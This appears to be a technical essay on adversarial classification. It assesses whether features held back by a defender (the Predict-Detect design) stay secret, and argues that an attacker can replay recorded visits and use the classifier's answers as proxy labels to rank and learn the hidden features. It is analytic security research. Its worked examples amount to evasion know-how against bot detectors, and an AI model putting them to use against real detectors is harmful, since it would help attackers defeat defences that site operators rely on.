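| Phishing pages | 46 | 96.3% | 92.1% | 88.2% | 3 |
| Spam | 499 | 96.2% | 95.9% | 95.4% | 10 |
| SpamAssassin email | 499 | 97.5% | 96.7% | 96.2% | 10 |
| Network intrusions | 122 | 98.1% | 97.1% | 92.1% | 4 |

Splitting the features in two lowers performance by about four points on the phishing data and by one point or less on the other datasets. This is good evidence that many security datasets have more features than a classifier needs. Since the exposed features already do nearly as well as the full set, the hidden features in such a system would mostly have high marginal relevance and low added relevance.

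These accuracies come from ordinary data without any attacks, so they don't show that the sets would fail independently. If an attacker who imitates one set of features also tends to get another set right, the hidden detector will be less useful than its accuracy suggests. Sethi and Kantardzic acknowledge that correlated features can change together in real systems and suggest more sophisticated ways of splitting the features.

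### The objection that fewer features make evasion easier

*Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2014) had already given defenders a reason not to drop features. It modelled a spammer who has an ideal message and uses a limited number of probes to look for the smallest change that gets it past the classifier. If every version that passes would change the message too much, the spammer sends the original. Substitutes make evasion easier, as when the spammer writes "cash" instead of "money" or misspells "clearance" as "claerance".

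Li and Vorobeychik trained four types of classifier on two email datasets and one of internet advertisements, varying the number of features from five to as many as 1,000. Without an attacker, error typically stopped falling after a certain number of features, but the number that gave the lowest error tended to be higher when there was an attacker, because spammers can freely use any word the classifier leaves out. They also built a classifier designed to account for the attacker's response, and it used more features as the attacker was allowed more probes.

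Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020) likewise warn in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* that selecting a subset of features can make a classifier easier to evade. They propose accounting for the attacker's likely manipulations when choosing which features to keep.

Sethi and Kantardzic accept slightly easier evasion in exchange for detection and recovery. Their experiments seem to show that the difference in evasion is negligible, since the attacker succeeded about 99% of the time whether or not the classifier used all the features.

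But their attacker has a much easier task than Li and Vorobeychik's spammer. Any accepted point counts as a success, even if it corresponds to no message that anyone would want to send. A spammer has to get an advertisement through, and each extra feature in the filter can rule out another way of wording it. Their attacker's evasion rate is already close to 100%, so it can't show how much easier hiding features would make the spammer's task.

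The harm done before the defender recovers also affects whether detection makes up for easier evasion. After an alarm in the single-attack streams, the defender collects 500 more inputs before retraining. About 250 of them are attacks, and nearly all get in. That might be tolerable for a website dealing with bots, but probably not for a company dealing with malware.

### Attackers the experiments left out

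No attacker in either study had a collection of natural inputs. The simulated bot-writer never saw a recording of a real visitor, so it could not learn which click timings go with human mouse speeds. Even one legitimate example would have given it a realistic set of values to copy for the hidden features. The low evasion rates against some hidden-feature models therefore apply only to attackers who choose those values without real examples.

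The attackers also didn't try to estimate how important the hidden features were. The evasion rate is a poor substitute for such an estimate, because an attacker might know that click timing matters and still get it wrong, or get it right by luck without knowing that it matters. The claim that probing can't reveal the importance of hidden features rests on the proof, and these experiments don't strengthen or weaken that claim.

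The simulated attackers also didn't adapt to the hidden detector. They kept disagreement below its threshold while probing, but then switched to attack samples all at once. An attacker who knew about the detector could send attack samples slowly enough to stay below the threshold too. The streams drew legitimate inputs from the same pool throughout, so the counts don't include false alarms that would occur if real users changed their behaviour.

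A brief search for work from 2019 to 2026 found no replication of either study and no test against an attacker who adapts to the design. Related research gives some reason to run such a test. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) showed that common methods for detecting changes in a data stream can miss changes that follow certain patterns. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) studied the opposite danger, that an attacker injects false data resembling a genuine change to trick the defender into retraining on them. It found that existing detectors couldn't distinguish such data from a genuine change, and proposed a detector that can be trained to do so.

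## The case that probing with real data is enough

The simulated attackers of 2018 filled in the hidden features at random. A bot-writer with logs from a comparable site could instead send recorded visits that include each visitor's real click timing. Predict-Detect allows this because outsiders submit every feature with every probe. The bot-writer doesn't know which recorded visitors were human, but the deployed classifier labels them mostly correctly, so its output on each visit can serve as a proxy for the missing true label.

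A few dozen probes using recorded visits can be enough to show that a hidden feature is informative. Sethi and Kantardzic thought no amount of probing could show this.

### Replaying recorded visits

In the example of the 200 invented visitors, the classifier uses only mouse speed, and it admits 110 visitors and rejects 90. Click timing looks human for 85 of the admitted visitors (77%) and 25 of the rejected ones (28%). From this gap of 49 percentage points, the bot-writer can conclude that click timing differs between the kinds of visitor the site is trying to separate. The last digit of the arrival time would show no gap beyond chance, so the bot-writer can distinguish the two features, which paired probes could never do.

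This doesn't contradict the proof about hidden features, which assumed that the attacker would send the same probes whether the hidden feature was useful or worthless. An attacker who probes with recorded visits doesn't meet that assumption. If click timing were worthless, the logs would contain different combinations of mouse speed and click timing, so the attacker would send different probes to the same rule.

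### Why the ranking survives the classifier's mistakes

Let $Y$ be 1 for a human and 0 for a bot, let $A$ be 1 if the classifier admits the visitor, and let $H$ be the value of a hidden feature. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of humans the classifier admits, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of bots it admits. Assume conditional independence, meaning that the hidden features are independent of the exposed ones among humans and also among bots. The classifier's answer $A$ depends only on exposed features, so $H$ and $A$ are also independent within each class.

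Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. It splits into a part that arises within the classes and a part that arises from the difference between them:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(H,A) = E[\mathrm{Cov}(H,A \mid Y)] + \mathrm{Cov}(E[H \mid Y],\, E[A \mid Y]).$$

Conditional independence makes the first part zero. For the second, write $\Delta$ for the average of $H$ among humans minus its average among bots, and $\pi$ for the share of humans. The average of $A$ differs between the classes by TPR − FPR, so

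$$\mathrm{Cov}(H,A) = \pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta\,(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}).$$

The covariance with the true class is $\mathrm{Cov}(H,Y) = \pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta$, and therefore

$$\mathrm{Cov}(H,A) = (\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})\;\mathrm{Cov}(H,Y).$$

In the example, TPR is 0.9 and FPR is 0.2. Click timing has a covariance of 0.175 with the true class and 0.1225 with the classifier's answer, which is 0.7 times as large.

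The factor TPR − FPR is the same for every hidden feature, so a bot-writer who ranks the hidden features by the size of their covariance with the answers gets the same order as someone who knew the true classes. This works even with a poor classifier, as long as it admits a larger share of humans than of bots. The classifier's mistakes can also be systematic. Here they follow strictly from mouse speed, but they look random to someone who sees only click timing, because within each class mouse speed carries no information about click timing.

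Covariance depends on the units of the feature, which makes it awkward for comparing milliseconds with counts. Dividing by the standard deviations gives correlations, and these obey an even simpler rule:

$$\mathrm{corr}(H,A) = \mathrm{corr}(H,Y)\cdot\mathrm{corr}(Y,A).$$

The defender in Predict-Detect ranks features by their F-value. With two classes and $n$ examples, the F-value equals $(n-2)\,r^2/(1-r^2)$, where $r$ is the feature's correlation with the class, so it rises with $r^2$. An attacker with enough recorded visits can therefore rank the hidden features by their squared correlation with the answers and get the defender's own ranking, which the design was meant to conceal.

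The result holds only among hidden features. Mouse speed alone determines whether the classifier admits a visitor, so admitted and rejected visitors differ by 100 points on mouse speed and by 49 points on click timing, although the two features predict the true class equally well.

### How many recorded visits it takes

Suppose a better classifier admits 95% of humans and 10% of bots, and humans and bots are equally common in the logs. A hidden yes-or-no feature, such as a pause before the click, is present in 80% of humans and 30% of bots.

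About 90.5% of the visitors the classifier admits are human, as are 5.3% of those it rejects. The pause therefore occurs in 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.905 = 75% of admitted visitors and 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.053 = 33% of rejected ones. The gap between admitted and rejected visitors is 0.43, compared with the true gap of 0.50 between human and non-human visitors.

The bot-writer can tell such a gap from chance by comparing it with its standard error. With $n$ visitors for each answer, the squared standard error is $[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]/n$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two observed shares. The table shows the $n$ at which the expected gap equals three standard errors, and how many visitors per class the bot-writer would need with true labels instead.

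| Feature present in humans, bots | True gap | Gap between admitted and rejected | Visits needed per answer | Visits needed per class with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 30% | 0.50 | 0.43 | 20 | 13 |
| 60%, 40% | 0.20 | 0.17 | 150 | 108 |
| 52.5%, 47.5% | 0.05 | 0.043 | 2,500 | 1,800 |

Strong features take few visits to find and weak ones take many, whether or not the classifier makes mistakes. For the weaker features, those mistakes raise the number of visits needed by nearly 40%.

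These sample sizes are somewhat optimistic. If the expected gap is three standard errors, the measured gap will fall below that threshold half the time. Doubling the sample raises the success rate to about nine in ten. An attacker who tests many features will also get false positives, on average one or two for every 500 useless features.

The bot-writer needs more data when the logs are unbalanced. If only 5% of the recorded visitors are bots, just over half of the visitors the same classifier rejects are humans, and the gap shrinks from 0.50 to 0.24. The bot-writer would need about 440 visits rather than 40, because rejections are rare. Logs with no bots would show no gap, however many visits they contained. The method needs both classes in the data, but the visits don't have to be labeled as bot or human.

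The bot-writer also doesn't have to send thousands of recorded visits to the site. If the classifier is linear, Lowd and Meek's attack recovers its weights from made-up probes, and the bot-writer can then run a copy on any number of visits at home. Replaying the recorded visits to the site may also be safe. If the logs contain the usual mix of visitors, the deployed classifier and the hidden detector will disagree on them about as often as on ordinary traffic, so the alarm won't go off.

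### Learning the hidden rule as well as the ranking

A bot-writer benefits more from knowing how to time clicks than from knowing that click timing matters. Sethi and colleagues say that probing won't reveal the exact values to mimic either, but a theorem from twenty years earlier suggests that it can if the inputs are natural.

*Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (Blum and Mitchell, 1998) describes co-training, a way to train classifiers from very few labelled examples. It uses data with two "views", or sets of features, either of which would be enough to determine the class. For a web page, one view might be the words on the page and the other the words in links that point to it. A classifier for each view labels examples for the other to learn from.

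Under their theorem, a learner can reach any desired accuracy from unlabelled data alone if three conditions hold. The views must be conditionally independent. The learner must start with a "weakly useful" predictor on the first view, meaning that, for some small number $\varepsilon$, the predictor labels at least a fraction $\varepsilon$ of examples positive, and those examples belong to the positive class at least $\varepsilon$ more often than examples in general. The rule on the second view must be of a type that an algorithm can learn efficiently from randomly mislabelled examples.

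In Predict-Detect, the deployed classifier can play the part of the starting predictor, with the exposed features as the first view and the hidden features as the second. The proof then runs as follows:

1. Use the classifier's answer on each natural input as a label for that input's hidden features.
2. Some labels are wrong. Let $\alpha$ be the share of true positives that get a negative label and $\beta$ the share of true negatives that get a positive one. By conditional independence, these mistakes are unrelated to the hidden features once the class is fixed, so they act like random noise.
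3. A weakly useful predictor guarantees that $\alpha + \beta$ is at most $1 - 4\varepsilon^2$, and so below 1.
4. Flip some of the labels at random, so that both classes have the same noise rate. That rate is below one half whenever $\alpha + \beta$ is below 1.
5. Run an algorithm that tolerates this kind of noise.

For the classifier above, $\alpha$ is 0.05 and $\beta$ is 0.10. Randomly changing about 5% of the classifier's acceptances to rejections gives a noise rate of 9.5% in both classes. An attacker who doesn't know $\alpha$ and $\beta$ can try flipping many different percentages of the labels and compare the resulting rules on fresh examples.

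The condition $\alpha + \beta < 1$ is equivalent to TPR > FPR, so it requires no more of the classifier than the covariance argument did. A site that admits only 30% of humans and 10% of bots meets it, even though the site mislabels most of its human visitors. The theorem's result is stronger, because it yields a rule that separates humans from bots by their clicks, and a bot-writer can use that rule to choose what to send. If the design depends on keeping the behaviour of real users secret, the defender's own classifier helps an attacker learn that behaviour from the logs.

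The theorem also assumes two views that each determine the class perfectly, which few real datasets offer. Blum and Mitchell called their model an over-simplification and tried the method on 1,051 web pages from four university computer science departments. The task was to pick out course home pages, which made up 22% of them. Starting from 12 labelled pages, they trained one classifier on page text and one on link text, and let each label more pages over 30 rounds.

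| Classifier | Error with 12 labelled pages | Error after co-training |
|---|---|---|
| Page text | 12.9% | 6.2% |
| Link text | 12.4% | 11.6% |
| Both combined | 11.1% | 5.0% |

Always answering "no" would have given an error of 22%. The gain for link text was small, perhaps because links contain few words. This was only one dataset and five runs, but the method worked even though the page text and link text were almost certainly not perfectly independent. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) has since recovered the theorem's error bounds as a special case of a broader result about models that learn from a weaker model's labels. The broader result also allows for dependent views.

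### What noisy labels do to other measures of importance

Covariance suits yes-or-no features, but for quantities such as reaction time, a bot-writer might prefer a measure that depends only on the order of the values. A common choice is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random human has a higher value than a random bot, counting ties as half. A useless feature scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1 if humans always have the higher values or 0 if bots do.

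Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, worked out what wrong labels do to this measure. Let $a$ be the share of bots among the visitors labelled human and $b$ the share of humans among those labelled bots. If the mislabelled visitors are otherwise typical of their true class, then

$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{noisy}} = (1-a-b)\,\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{true}} + \frac{a+b}{2}.$$

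Noise pulls every score towards 0.5 by the same proportion, so the order of the scores doesn't change. For the classifier in the worked example, $a$ is 0.095 and $b$ is 0.053, so each score keeps 85% of its distance from 0.5. The score for the pause before the click drops from 0.75 to 0.71, a score of 0.90 drops to 0.84, and a score of 0.60 drops to 0.585.

Menon and colleagues proved the same for the balanced error, the average of the error rates in the two classes, and credit Blum and Mitchell with an earlier version. They also gave strong evidence that few other measures share this property. Ordinary accuracy generally doesn't, so a bot-writer who chose the candidate rule with the highest accuracy against proxy labels could choose the wrong one, particularly if one class is rare.

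The attacker can rank the features by importance more easily than measure how important each one is. To undo the shrinkage, the attacker would have to know $a$ and $b$, which means knowing how often the classifier is wrong. Under these assumptions, though, the classifier's mistakes can only shrink a gap, so apart from sampling error, a measured gap of 0.43 means a true gap of at least 0.43.

### A good split helps the attacker

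Co-training works well if each set of features supports an accurate classifier and the two sets are not too closely related. Predict-Detect has almost the same requirements, since the defender needs two accurate models, ideally built from uncorrelated features. Sethi and Kantardzic illustrate it with a face and a fingerprint, and Blum and Mitchell used a similar example for co-training, finding the US president in television broadcasts by face in one view and by voice in the other.

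Each property that makes the split good for the defender also makes the proxy labels better for the attacker. If the two sets of features are independent within each class, a bot that has learned to fake mouse speed gets no help with click timing, so the hidden detector can catch it. The same independence keeps errors about mouse speed from distorting what the answers show about click timing. *Efficient Generalization via Multimodal Co-Training under Data Scarcity and Distribution Shift* (2025) similarly argues that labels two views agree on become more reliable as the views approach conditional independence. Accuracy also helps both sides. On the mouse-movement data, half the features were enough for 99.8% accuracy, and a classifier that accurate would give the wrong proxy label about once in 500 visits.

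The defender could make the proxy labels noisier by deploying a worse classifier, but it would lose too much accuracy for the protection it gained. The number of visits an attacker needs is roughly proportional to $1/(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})^2$. To quadruple that number, the defender in the worked example would have to cut TPR − FPR from 0.85 to 0.425, which would lower accuracy from 92.5% to about 71%.

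A search found nobody who had made this argument against held-back features, so its application to Predict-Detect here is inferred from the theorems, without an experiment to support it. The closest published work is *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (Adler, Falk and colleagues, 2016). It starts from redlining, in which American lenders left race out of their decisions but used postcodes that were strongly linked to it. A test that scrambles the race column would find no influence from race. The paper's method instead alters the other columns until they no longer predict race, then measures how much accuracy the model loses.

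Like the proxy-label attack, that audit uses real data to find a connection between a model and a feature that isn't one of the model's inputs. Made-up loan applications wouldn't work because they wouldn't link race to postcode. But Adler and colleagues ask how much a model depends on information that other features carry about race, while the bot-writer wants to know how much click timing helps to tell humans from bots.

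### How much of this is due to probing?

Sethi and Kantardzic have an obvious reply: the attacker learned from the logs. Their claim was about probing alone, and read literally it survives.

But the logs alone may not be enough either. Suppose again that there are two yes-or-no features. The legitimate example is equally likely to be any of the four combinations, and the malicious example always has the opposite value on both features. The classifier checks only $X_1$, and the attacker wants to know which value of $X_2$ is legitimate.

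- With answers only, the attacker learns the legitimate value of $X_1$, and both values of $X_2$ remain equally likely.
- With unlabelled logs only, the attacker might see that every visitor is either (1, 1) or (0, 0). That shows that the features always match, but not which of the two visitors is legitimate.
- With both, one probe is enough. If the classifier accepts (1, 1), the legitimate value of $X_2$ is 1.

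Neither source carries any information about the secret by itself, and together they give it away completely. In the notation used earlier, with $D$ for the natural inputs, $J$ for the secret, $R$ for the rule and $T$ for the record of probes and answers, the attacker's total information is

$$I(J; D, T) = I(J;D) + I(J;T \mid D), \qquad I(J;T \mid D) \le I(J;R \mid D).$$

The first term is what the attacker could learn without querying the classifier, and the second is what probing adds. The rule can be informative to someone who has the logs even if it is useless on its own, so that $I(J;R)$ is zero.

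For some attackers the second term is close to zero. A bot-writer who has a large sample of visits with true labels can compare humans with bots directly, and the classifier's answers would only be a less accurate copy of those labels. *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems* (2017) calls an attacker with labelled data and no access to the classifier "blind". The table of sample sizes shows that a blind attacker ranks features better than one who probes with the same amount of unlabelled data.

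A fair test of what probing reveals has to compare two attackers who have the same data, only one of whom can probe the classifier. Privacy researchers adopted this kind of comparison after they had counted information as leaked by a model when attackers could have inferred it from their own data.

### The no-probe baseline

In an attribute inference attack, an attacker who knows most of a person's record tries to infer the missing entry using a model trained on such records. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) compared these attacks with imputation, a standard statistical method that fills in a missing value from known ones without using the attacked model.

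One of their tests used Texas hospital records and a neural network that predicted which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had undergone. The attacker had to pick the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic out of 10,000. Random picks would be right about 28% of the time, the share of patients who were Hispanic. The table shows the share of correct picks for attackers with different amounts of their own data. The black-box attacker combines imputation with the network's confidence scores.

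| | 5,000 records | 500 records | 50 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation, no access to the model | 62% | 39% | 24% |
| Imputation plus black-box access | 60% | 42% | 33% |

The confidence scores without imputation did no better than random picks. Access to the model added nothing with 5,000 records but seems to have helped with 50, although most of the differences in favour of black-box access across the study were within the margin of error. Jayaraman and Evans conclude that black-box attacks rarely reveal anything an attacker couldn't learn without the model, and that the model is useful mainly to attackers who know little about the population.

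How well an attack seems to work can depend on the baseline. *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025) describes an attack that looked 22% more precise than guessing from how common each value was, but was only 3% more precise than the same attack on people outside the training data. Researchers now include such checks from the start. For example, *Neighborhood Watch* (2026), on privacy in synthetic data, compares its attack with a baseline learned from separate data to avoid mistaking imputation for a leak.

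Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz (2025), in *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability*, object that imputation performs so well only if the attacker's data follow the same distribution as the target's, which they consider unrealistic. They varied the correlation between the sensitive attribute and the output in the training data, but kept the imputing attacker's outside data the same. At high correlations, imputation did poorly, while attacks that queried the model improved. A bot-writer with labelled visits from a very different website would have a similar problem. The target's own classifier reflects the population it serves, but running another site's logs through it wouldn't make those logs representative.

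Only the method of this comparison carries over to held-back features, because those attackers were guessing one person's missing entry and their models had used the sensitive attribute as an input. The same baseline can still be worked out for the bot-writer, and even without labels it is higher than one might expect.

Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, showed how to rank yes-or-no predictors of unknown quality from their predictions alone. If the predictors make independent errors within each class, the covariance of any two is the product of their class gaps, times a factor that depends only on how common the classes are. A yes-or-no feature is a crude predictor, so the result applies to features as well. (The proxy-label formula is the same result with the classifier's answer as one of the two predictors.)

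Suppose three features have gaps of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.3, and humans and bots are equally common. The covariances are then 0.0875 for the first and second, 0.0375 for the first and third, and 0.0525 for the second and third. A bot-writer who sees only these three numbers can recover the first gap:

$$2\sqrt{\frac{0.0875 \times 0.0375}{0.0525}} = 0.5.$$

The bot-writer can calculate the other two gaps in the same way, without labels or probes. The calculation doesn't identify which group is human, but the bot-writer could work that out from their own bots. Blum and Mitchell make a similar point about co-training. Under conditional independence, the only rules that fit the unlabelled data are the true one, its reverse, and the two trivial rules that put everything in one class.

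Probing has two advantages over this baseline. The method of Parisi and colleagues requires every feature to be independent of every other within each class, which is a strong assumption for five measurements of the same click. Proxy labels require only that the hidden features be independent of the exposed ones within each class, and the hidden features may depend on each other in any way. The classifier's answer also combines many exposed features, so it usually tracks the true class more closely than any single feature does.

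Probing should help most when the attacker has many recorded visits but few labels. With 50 labelled visits per class, an attacker can detect gaps of about 0.3 at three standard errors. Proxy labels from the defender's classifier for 5,000 more visits would lower that to about 0.05. Even then, the attacker could instead train a rough classifier on the few labelled visits, leaving out the feature under test, and use it to label the rest. If that classifier labelled 75% of humans and 25% of bots as human, detecting a gap of 0.05 would take about 7,200 visits with each label, compared with 2,500 using the defender's classifier. Access to the defender's classifier would therefore reduce the data needed by about two thirds.

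## Which kind of importance can be recovered

Sethi and Kantardzic hold that no amount of probing reveals how important a hidden feature is, while the proxy-label argument suggests that 40 recorded visits can be enough. These claims mostly concern different kinds of importance. Nobody disputes that probing reveals reliance, meaning how much the classifier uses a feature. Paired probes show, for example, that the classifier ignores click timing. Proxy labels measure marginal relevance if conditional independence holds. Neither method measures added relevance, which is how much the defender would gain by adding the feature to the classifier.

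*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) sorts measures of importance by what a score of zero means, and its categories include these three. It proves that the features a model ignores are exactly those that add no information about the outcome, provided that the model always gives the true outcome, no feature follows from the others, and some technical conditions hold. But real classifiers make mistakes, and a hidden feature might explain them, so an attacker can't assume that a feature the classifier ignores adds nothing. The error rate limits how much hidden features can add. If a classifier is right 99.8% of the time, they can add at most 0.2 percentage points of accuracy.

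### Two sites that look the same from outside

Suppose a site admits visitors whose pointer traced a path to the button and rejects those whose click came without one. It also records whether the device has a touchscreen, but the classifier ignores this. Half of all visits have a pointer path and 20% come from touchscreens, and the two are unrelated. The classifier is right about 80% of visitors. Here are two invented explanations for its mistakes:

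- At the random-error site, the classifier is wrong about a random fifth of visitors, for reasons unrelated to anything the site records.
- At the touchscreen site, every mistake involves a touchscreen. Desktop users leave a pointer path and desktop bots don't. On a phone, a finger lands directly on the button, so a pointer path is the sign of a bot. A visitor is human if exactly one of "pointer path" and "touchscreen" is true, a relation that logicians call exclusive or (XOR).

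| Pointer path | Touchscreen | Visitors per 100 | Answer | Humans at the random-error site | Humans at the touchscreen site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 40 | admit | 32 | 40 |
| no | no | 40 | reject | 8 | 0 |
| yes | yes | 10 | admit | 8 | 0 |
| no | yes | 10 | reject | 2 | 10 |

A bot-writer with unlimited probes and unlimited unlabelled logs can fill in only the first four columns, which are the same for both sites. Yet adding the touchscreen flag to the classifier would not improve accuracy at the random-error site, while at the touchscreen site it would raise accuracy by 20 points, to 100%.

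The earlier proof about probing assumed an attacker with no outside data. Here the attacker has unlimited natural inputs and still can't learn the flag's added relevance. *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (Steinhardt and Liang, 2016) gives the general reason, which is that unlabelled data contain no information about how the class depends on the inputs. Without further assumptions, that dependence could be anything.

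The proxy-label attack correctly finds here that the touchscreen flag has zero marginal relevance. Touchscreens account for 20% of admitted visitors and 20% of rejected ones, so the attack finds no gap. This matches the flag's true marginal relevance at both sites, where 20% of humans and 20% of bots use touchscreens. The attacker's only mistake is concluding that the flag is useless. That would follow if conditional independence held, as it does at the random-error site. Conditional independence fails at the touchscreen site because no human there has both a pointer path and a touchscreen.

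### What a few labels add

An attacker can usually tell the two sites apart with a handful of true labels. At the touchscreen site, the classifier is wrong about every touchscreen visitor and right about everyone else. At the random-error site, a labelled visit fits that pattern with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so ten visits all fit it with probability $0.68^{10}$, or about 2%. An attacker who can choose which visits to label needs even fewer. If they label three touchscreen visits at the random-error site, the classifier will be wrong about all three only 0.8% of the time.

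Ten labels are enough only because the attacker is choosing between two known possibilities and knows which feature to examine. Searching for an unknown combination is much harder. In one simulation, Raskutti and colleagues generated data with 18 features, six of which mattered only in pairs, depending on whether their signs matched. They measured how much worse a flexible model predicted without each feature. This measure is designed to detect added relevance, but with 500 labelled examples it failed to identify the features that mattered.

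### Features that score high and add little

An attacker can also overrate a feature. Crossing time adds no information because it duplicates mouse speed, yet it looks human for every admitted visitor and for no rejected one, a gap of 100 percentage points. A bot-writer who ranks hidden features by this gap would put crossing time ahead of click timing, which does add information but has a gap of only 49 points.

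An attacker can catch this error without labels, because the logs show that crossing time follows from mouse speed. Looser connections are harder to interpret. In the example of the 200 visitors, click timing and mouse speed were independent within each class. Suppose instead that visitors who move the pointer like a human also tend to click like one, and that click timing has no other connection to the class. The logs could contain the same numbers of each combination, and the gap between admitted and rejected visitors would still be 49 points. But the true gap between humans and bots would be 35 points instead of 70, and click timing would add nothing instead of 3.5 points.

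So without conditional independence, natural inputs and the classifier's answers aren't enough to determine marginal relevance either. The rule that the classifier's mistakes can only shrink a gap also fails, because the measured gap here is larger than the true one.

A measured gap can even point in the wrong direction. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) describes a hypothetical blood glucose test for diabetes, taken by patients who were supposed to skip breakfast but didn't. Glucose equals 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 for patients with diabetes, plus random noise. Fifteen percent of the patients have diabetes, and breakfasts average 60 grams of carbohydrate both for them and for the other patients.

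Suppose a clinic's classifier uses only glucose, with the best possible cut-off, and breakfast size is a hidden feature. With Martin and Haufe's numbers, the patients it flags have eaten 71 grams on average and the others 58, so proxy labels would suggest that people with diabetes eat bigger breakfasts. Breakfast size has no marginal relevance, but it has added relevance because a big breakfast also raises glucose. Using it would raise the best accuracy from 95.0% to 98.5%. Among patients with the same glucose reading, those who ate more are less likely to have diabetes, the reverse of what the proxy labels suggest.

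Conditional independence rules out all these cases, but even then a feature can be easy to find and add no accuracy. In the earlier example, the classifier admits 95% of humans and 10% of bots, and 40 visits were enough to detect a pause before the click, which is present in 80% of humans and 30% of bots. With equal numbers of humans and bots, the odds that an admitted visitor is human are 9.5 to 1. Under conditional independence, the absence of a pause multiplies those odds by 0.2/0.7, giving 2.7 to 1, so the best guess is still "human". Similarly, a pause doesn't make a rejected visitor more likely human than not. If the classifier uses a single yes-or-no feature, adding the pause would never change a decision, although it would change how confident the defender should be.

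### Acting on the wrong kind of importance

Attackers mostly want to know which features are important to decide which ones to fake. The hidden detector in Predict-Detect uses only hidden features, so it can't combine an exposed feature with a hidden one, such as pointer path with touchscreen. Marginal relevance is therefore a reasonable guide against that detector. Added relevance matters more once the defender retrains, since the new classifier may combine features that the old design kept separate.

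At the touchscreen site, a bot-writer who thinks the flag is useless will fake a pointer path and leave the flag unchanged. If the bots report the same mix of devices as other visitors, a retrained classifier that uses both features will catch a fifth of them. If the bots all run on simulated phones, it will catch all of them. A bot-writer who knew the flag was useful would report a desktop computer every time, and the classifier would catch none of the bots.

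An attacker who overrates a feature wastes effort on it. A bot-writer with time to fake only one more feature might choose crossing time, which is already right if the bot moves the pointer at human speed. Click timing would stay wrong, and the hidden detector could still detect it. In the glucose example, acting on the gap would backfire. Someone hoping for a false all-clear would claim to have eaten little, which would make the same glucose reading more suspicious in a test that accounts for breakfast.

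### The same dispute about explaining models

Researchers who explain the outputs of machine-learning models have had a similar argument, much of it about Shapley values. This method, borrowed from game theory, shares out credit for one prediction among the input's features. It reveals the features one at a time, notes how much each changes the expected output, and averages the changes over every possible order. To calculate an expected output, it has to fill in the features not yet revealed, and there are two common ways to do so:

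$$v_{\text{obs}}(S) = E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S], \qquad v_{\text{int}}(S) = E[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})].$$

Here $f$ is the model, $S$ is the set of revealed features, $x_S$ is their values, and $\bar S$ is the set of features not yet revealed. The observational version draws the unrevealed values from real inputs that share the revealed values. The interventional version draws them from all real inputs, which removes any dependence between revealed and unrevealed features.

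Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show the difference with a model that returns $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$. In the data, $x_1$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and $x_2$ always equals $x_1$. For the input (1, 1), the expected output is one half before either value is revealed. Under the observational version, revealing $x_2$ first also reveals $x_1$, so the expected output rises to 1 and $x_2$ is credited with one half. Revealing $x_2$ second changes nothing, so its average credit is one quarter, even though the model never uses it. Under the interventional version, $x_2$ gets zero credit. Janzing and colleagues conclude that the interventional version is the right one.

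Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found the same effect in a model of diabetes progression trained on data from 442 patients. The model used only three of ten features, but the observational version also gave credit to the other seven. They warn that someone checking a model for fairness might wrongly conclude that it is sensitive to a feature it doesn't use.

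Whether this is a fault depends on the question, as Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* They trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, leaving out body mass index. The observational version still gave body mass index credit, because it is correlated with features in the model. They then tested each version on a task:

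- For a model of loan defaults, they ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set them to the average one by one, up to ten. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking. The observational one spent some of the changes on features that the model didn't use.
- In data on 1,000 genes, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them and trained a model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40.

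The bot-writer's paired probes are likewise interventional, while replayed visits are observational because they keep the natural connections between features. Like the loan applicants, an attacker who only wants to change the deployed classifier's answer should ignore hidden features. An attacker trying to learn about humans and bots is more like the gene researchers.

But the observational version doesn't measure added relevance either. It is computed from only the inputs and the model's outputs, which the bot-writer already has, so it can't distinguish the random-error site from the touchscreen site and gives the touchscreen flag zero at both.

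True labels don't fix this if the measure still averages over the orders in which features can be revealed. *MinShap* (2026) describes a chain in which $X_1$ influences $X_2$, which influences $X_3$, which influences the outcome. Someone who knows $X_3$ learns nothing more from $X_1$, but $X_1$ still gets a positive Shapley value because some orders reveal it before the others. The paper proposes taking a feature's smallest contribution instead of its average. When Raskutti and colleagues tried this on features that matter only in pairs, all of them scored zero, because each contributes nothing until its partner is known.

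The audit for indirect influence by Adler and colleagues, which removes a feature's information from the other columns, has similar limits. One test included the row number, its double and its negative as features, which all carry the same information. A decision tree that used only the row number classified everything correctly. Scrambling the double or the negative left its accuracy at 100%, but removing all information about either one cut it to 53%. One variant of the audit replaces the true labels with the model's own predictions, as the bot-writer does. The audit would therefore rate crossing time highly even though it adds nothing, and would give zero to the touchscreen flag, which could add 20 points.

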